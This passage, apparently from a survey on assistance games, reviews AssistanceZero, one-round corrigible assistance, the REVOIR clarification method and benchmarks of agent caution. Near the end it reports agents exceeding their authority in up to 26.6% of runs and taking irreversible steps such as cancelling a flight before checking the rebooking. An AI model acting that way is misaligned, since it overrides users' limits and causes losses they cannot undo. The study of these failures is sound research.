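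An assistant's helpfulness also depended on the model of the person used in training. Assistants trained with simulated people who built almost perfectly were the least helpful to other simulated people. The best training partners combined imitation of real players with some planning, and built at about the speed of real people. With such a partner, AssistanceZero cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant that learned by imitating a human helper cut them only to 241.

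Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to build. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

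This is good evidence that an approximate planner can learn what someone wants in a problem far too large for an exact belief. The game has no catastrophes, though, so it can't test whether the planner would avoid them. A misplaced block loses 1 point, and breaking it earns the point back. An assistant that places any block that is more likely right than wrong will do well in this game, but the same habit would be disastrous in the folder problem.

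### When one action can settle the goal

QMDP's assumption is sometimes true. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of assistance games in which a person can reveal her goal with her next action without losing anything. In its example, a person and a robot each have one more block to add to a structure. One design needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

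A robot that interprets her literally assumes that she ignores how it will respond. If she wants the first design, she must place her block at the side. If she wants the second, she is equally likely to choose either position. If the robot initially gives the first design a probability of b, seeing a block at the side raises that probability to 2b/(1 + b). When b is 20%, it rises to only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second design. If she places her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and completes the same design. She cannot get the first design whenever b is below one third.

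A robot can avoid this by expecting her to choose with its response in mind. A person who wants the second design can put her block on top without losing anything, so a block on the side clearly signals that she wants the first. If both of them reason this way, her action removes all uncertainty, and a planner that looks ahead only to that moment is exactly optimal. Computing the solution takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to the person times the number available to the robot.

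The proof assumes that she chooses almost perfectly and follows the expected convention. If she does not, and b is again 20%, two thirds of the blocks at the side will come from people who want the second design, but the robot will treat every one as proof that the person wants the first. The paper argues that such a robot still responds more readily to what people do and so gives them more control.

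The learning algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues are guaranteed to approach about 63% of the best joint policy's value. Over T rounds, their total shortfall from that level is of order T^(3/4), so in a run 10,000 times longer, the total grows 1,000-fold and the average per round falls to a tenth. If the two players share a string of random numbers, the total shortfall improves to order T^(1/2).

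A guarantee of 63% is weak protection against disasters. If destroying the owner's work scores 0 in the folder problem and the right deletion scores 110, an assistant that destroyed the work in 37% of rounds would still meet the 63% standard. Since no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in general, designers need to find special features of their problem, such as a question the owner can answer quickly and reliably.

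### A language assistant that weighs its questions

A language model has no list of a user's possible intentions, and the usual POMDP solvers can't search over sentences. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that estimates the value of a question by simulation. In its question-answering version, a language model proposes five possible intentions and scores how well each fits the conversation, which gives an approximate belief. For each candidate question, the model simulates a reply under each intention, updates the belief and estimates how good its answer would then be. REVOIR asks the best question only if the estimated value of asking it, minus the user's effort, exceeds the value of answering now.

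The penalty for the user's effort depends on word budgets. A message within its budget has no penalty, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget. Answers score between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance she means the 1947 film and a 30% chance she means the 1994 remake. If it answers for the 1947 film, its expected score is 0.7. A short question raises this to 1, so the assistant should ask. If the question took 150 words and the budget was 100, the penalty would be 0.5, and the assistant should answer at once.

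The assistant should also answer at once if the user can easily correct it. Its first answer satisfies her 70% of the time, and her correction leads to the right answer the other 30%, so the expected score is already 1. This reasoning holds only if the mistake is reversible, since correcting the assistant after it deletes the wrong folder does not restore her work.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with simulated users on ambiguous factual questions. With a small language model, REVOIR reached a correctness score of 0.55 with 4.4 questions on average. A version that chose questions by how much they reduced uncertainty never scored above 0.54. It asked up to nine questions because it continued after the answers had stopped improving its response. When users could correct its answers, only REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total. These gains are modest, since the same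 language model scored 0.54 with 3.8 questions when simply prompted to reason and then ask or answer.

The advantage was clearer in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant had to cook while respecting preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR.

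Giving a model more time to reason did not have the same effect. Reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as their effort increased, apparently because they used the extra effort to compose an answer. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did better by answering directly than with any question-asking method, because its long answers covered several interpretations at once. That is a sensible way to handle an ambiguous question about a film, but not an ambiguous request to delete one of two folders, because deleting both would remove the one the user wanted to keep.

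REVOIR also coped when 20% of the simulated users' replies were dismissive, such as "Just go with your best guess." These replies carry little information but do not mislead, so a user who approved requests without reading them would be a harder test. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks only one question ahead and still needs testing with real users.

Considering only five intentions is a more serious limitation for catastrophic risks. Five random draws would miss a one-in-a-thousand possibility 99.5% of the time, and a model that proposes the most plausible intentions is even less likely to include it. Neither test involved a severe loss, so REVOIR's results support the claim that valuing information makes questions efficient, but they don't show that it prevents disasters.

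### What current agents do before they act

Companies now offer language-model agents that send email, edit files and make purchases. These agents are not belief-space planners, which compute a probability for each possible reward function and then maximise expected return, so their mistakes do not directly test the claim about optimal planners. Their behaviour does show whether ordinary training has produced the caution that such a planner would have.

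*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is reasonable, but deleting it permanently may require permission. Matched pairs of scenarios differed in a single feature, such as whether the user could undo the action.

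The models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model, and when the stakes were higher, by 0 to 65 points. An optimal planner's threshold for asking, c/C, falls as the possible loss grows, so most of the models moved in the right direction. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because 13 of the 24 pairs meant to vary stakes or reversibility also changed something else.

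Those results come from asking a model to judge a proposed action. When Pochampally had the models carry out the tasks with simulated tools, every one stopped to ask less often than its judgements suggested. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Testing only a model's judgements can therefore make it look much more careful than it is.

Agreement with people can also mislead. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios, and it agreed with the human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet its decision changed in only nine of 48 matched pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that agreed with the annotators most, acted equally often in both scenarios of each of the 12 pairs that varied the stakes. Like the program that deletes a folder whenever its counter reaches three, it could match good decisions without responding to what was at risk.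 The annotators are also an imperfect standard, since they were unanimous on only 79 scenarios.

Agents also need to check facts in the right order. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and should refuse or ask for clarification in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair completely right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% right, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. Success at ordinary tasks was largely unrelated to knowing when to stop.

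Some agents took an irreversible step and only then noticed the problem. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure might cancel first, find no window seat, and tell the traveller that the rebooking had failed, leaving her without a flight. An exact planner that was unsure whether a window seat was available would check before cancelling, because checking takes little effort and the cancellation is permanent.

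Pochampally also summarises AuthorizationBench, which has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. The agents tested exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and less often when they asked the user first. This fits the view that asking prevents harm, although agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways.

Three of the models did much better when Pochampally gave them written rules that determined the right decision, with accuracy between 97.3% and 100%. A company can therefore prevent many foreseeable mistakes by telling an agent always to ask before a permanent deletion, without building a planner that can work out when to ask. Such a rule helps only with actions that somebody thought to include, and designers can miss important cases, as Lavaland's designer did with lava.
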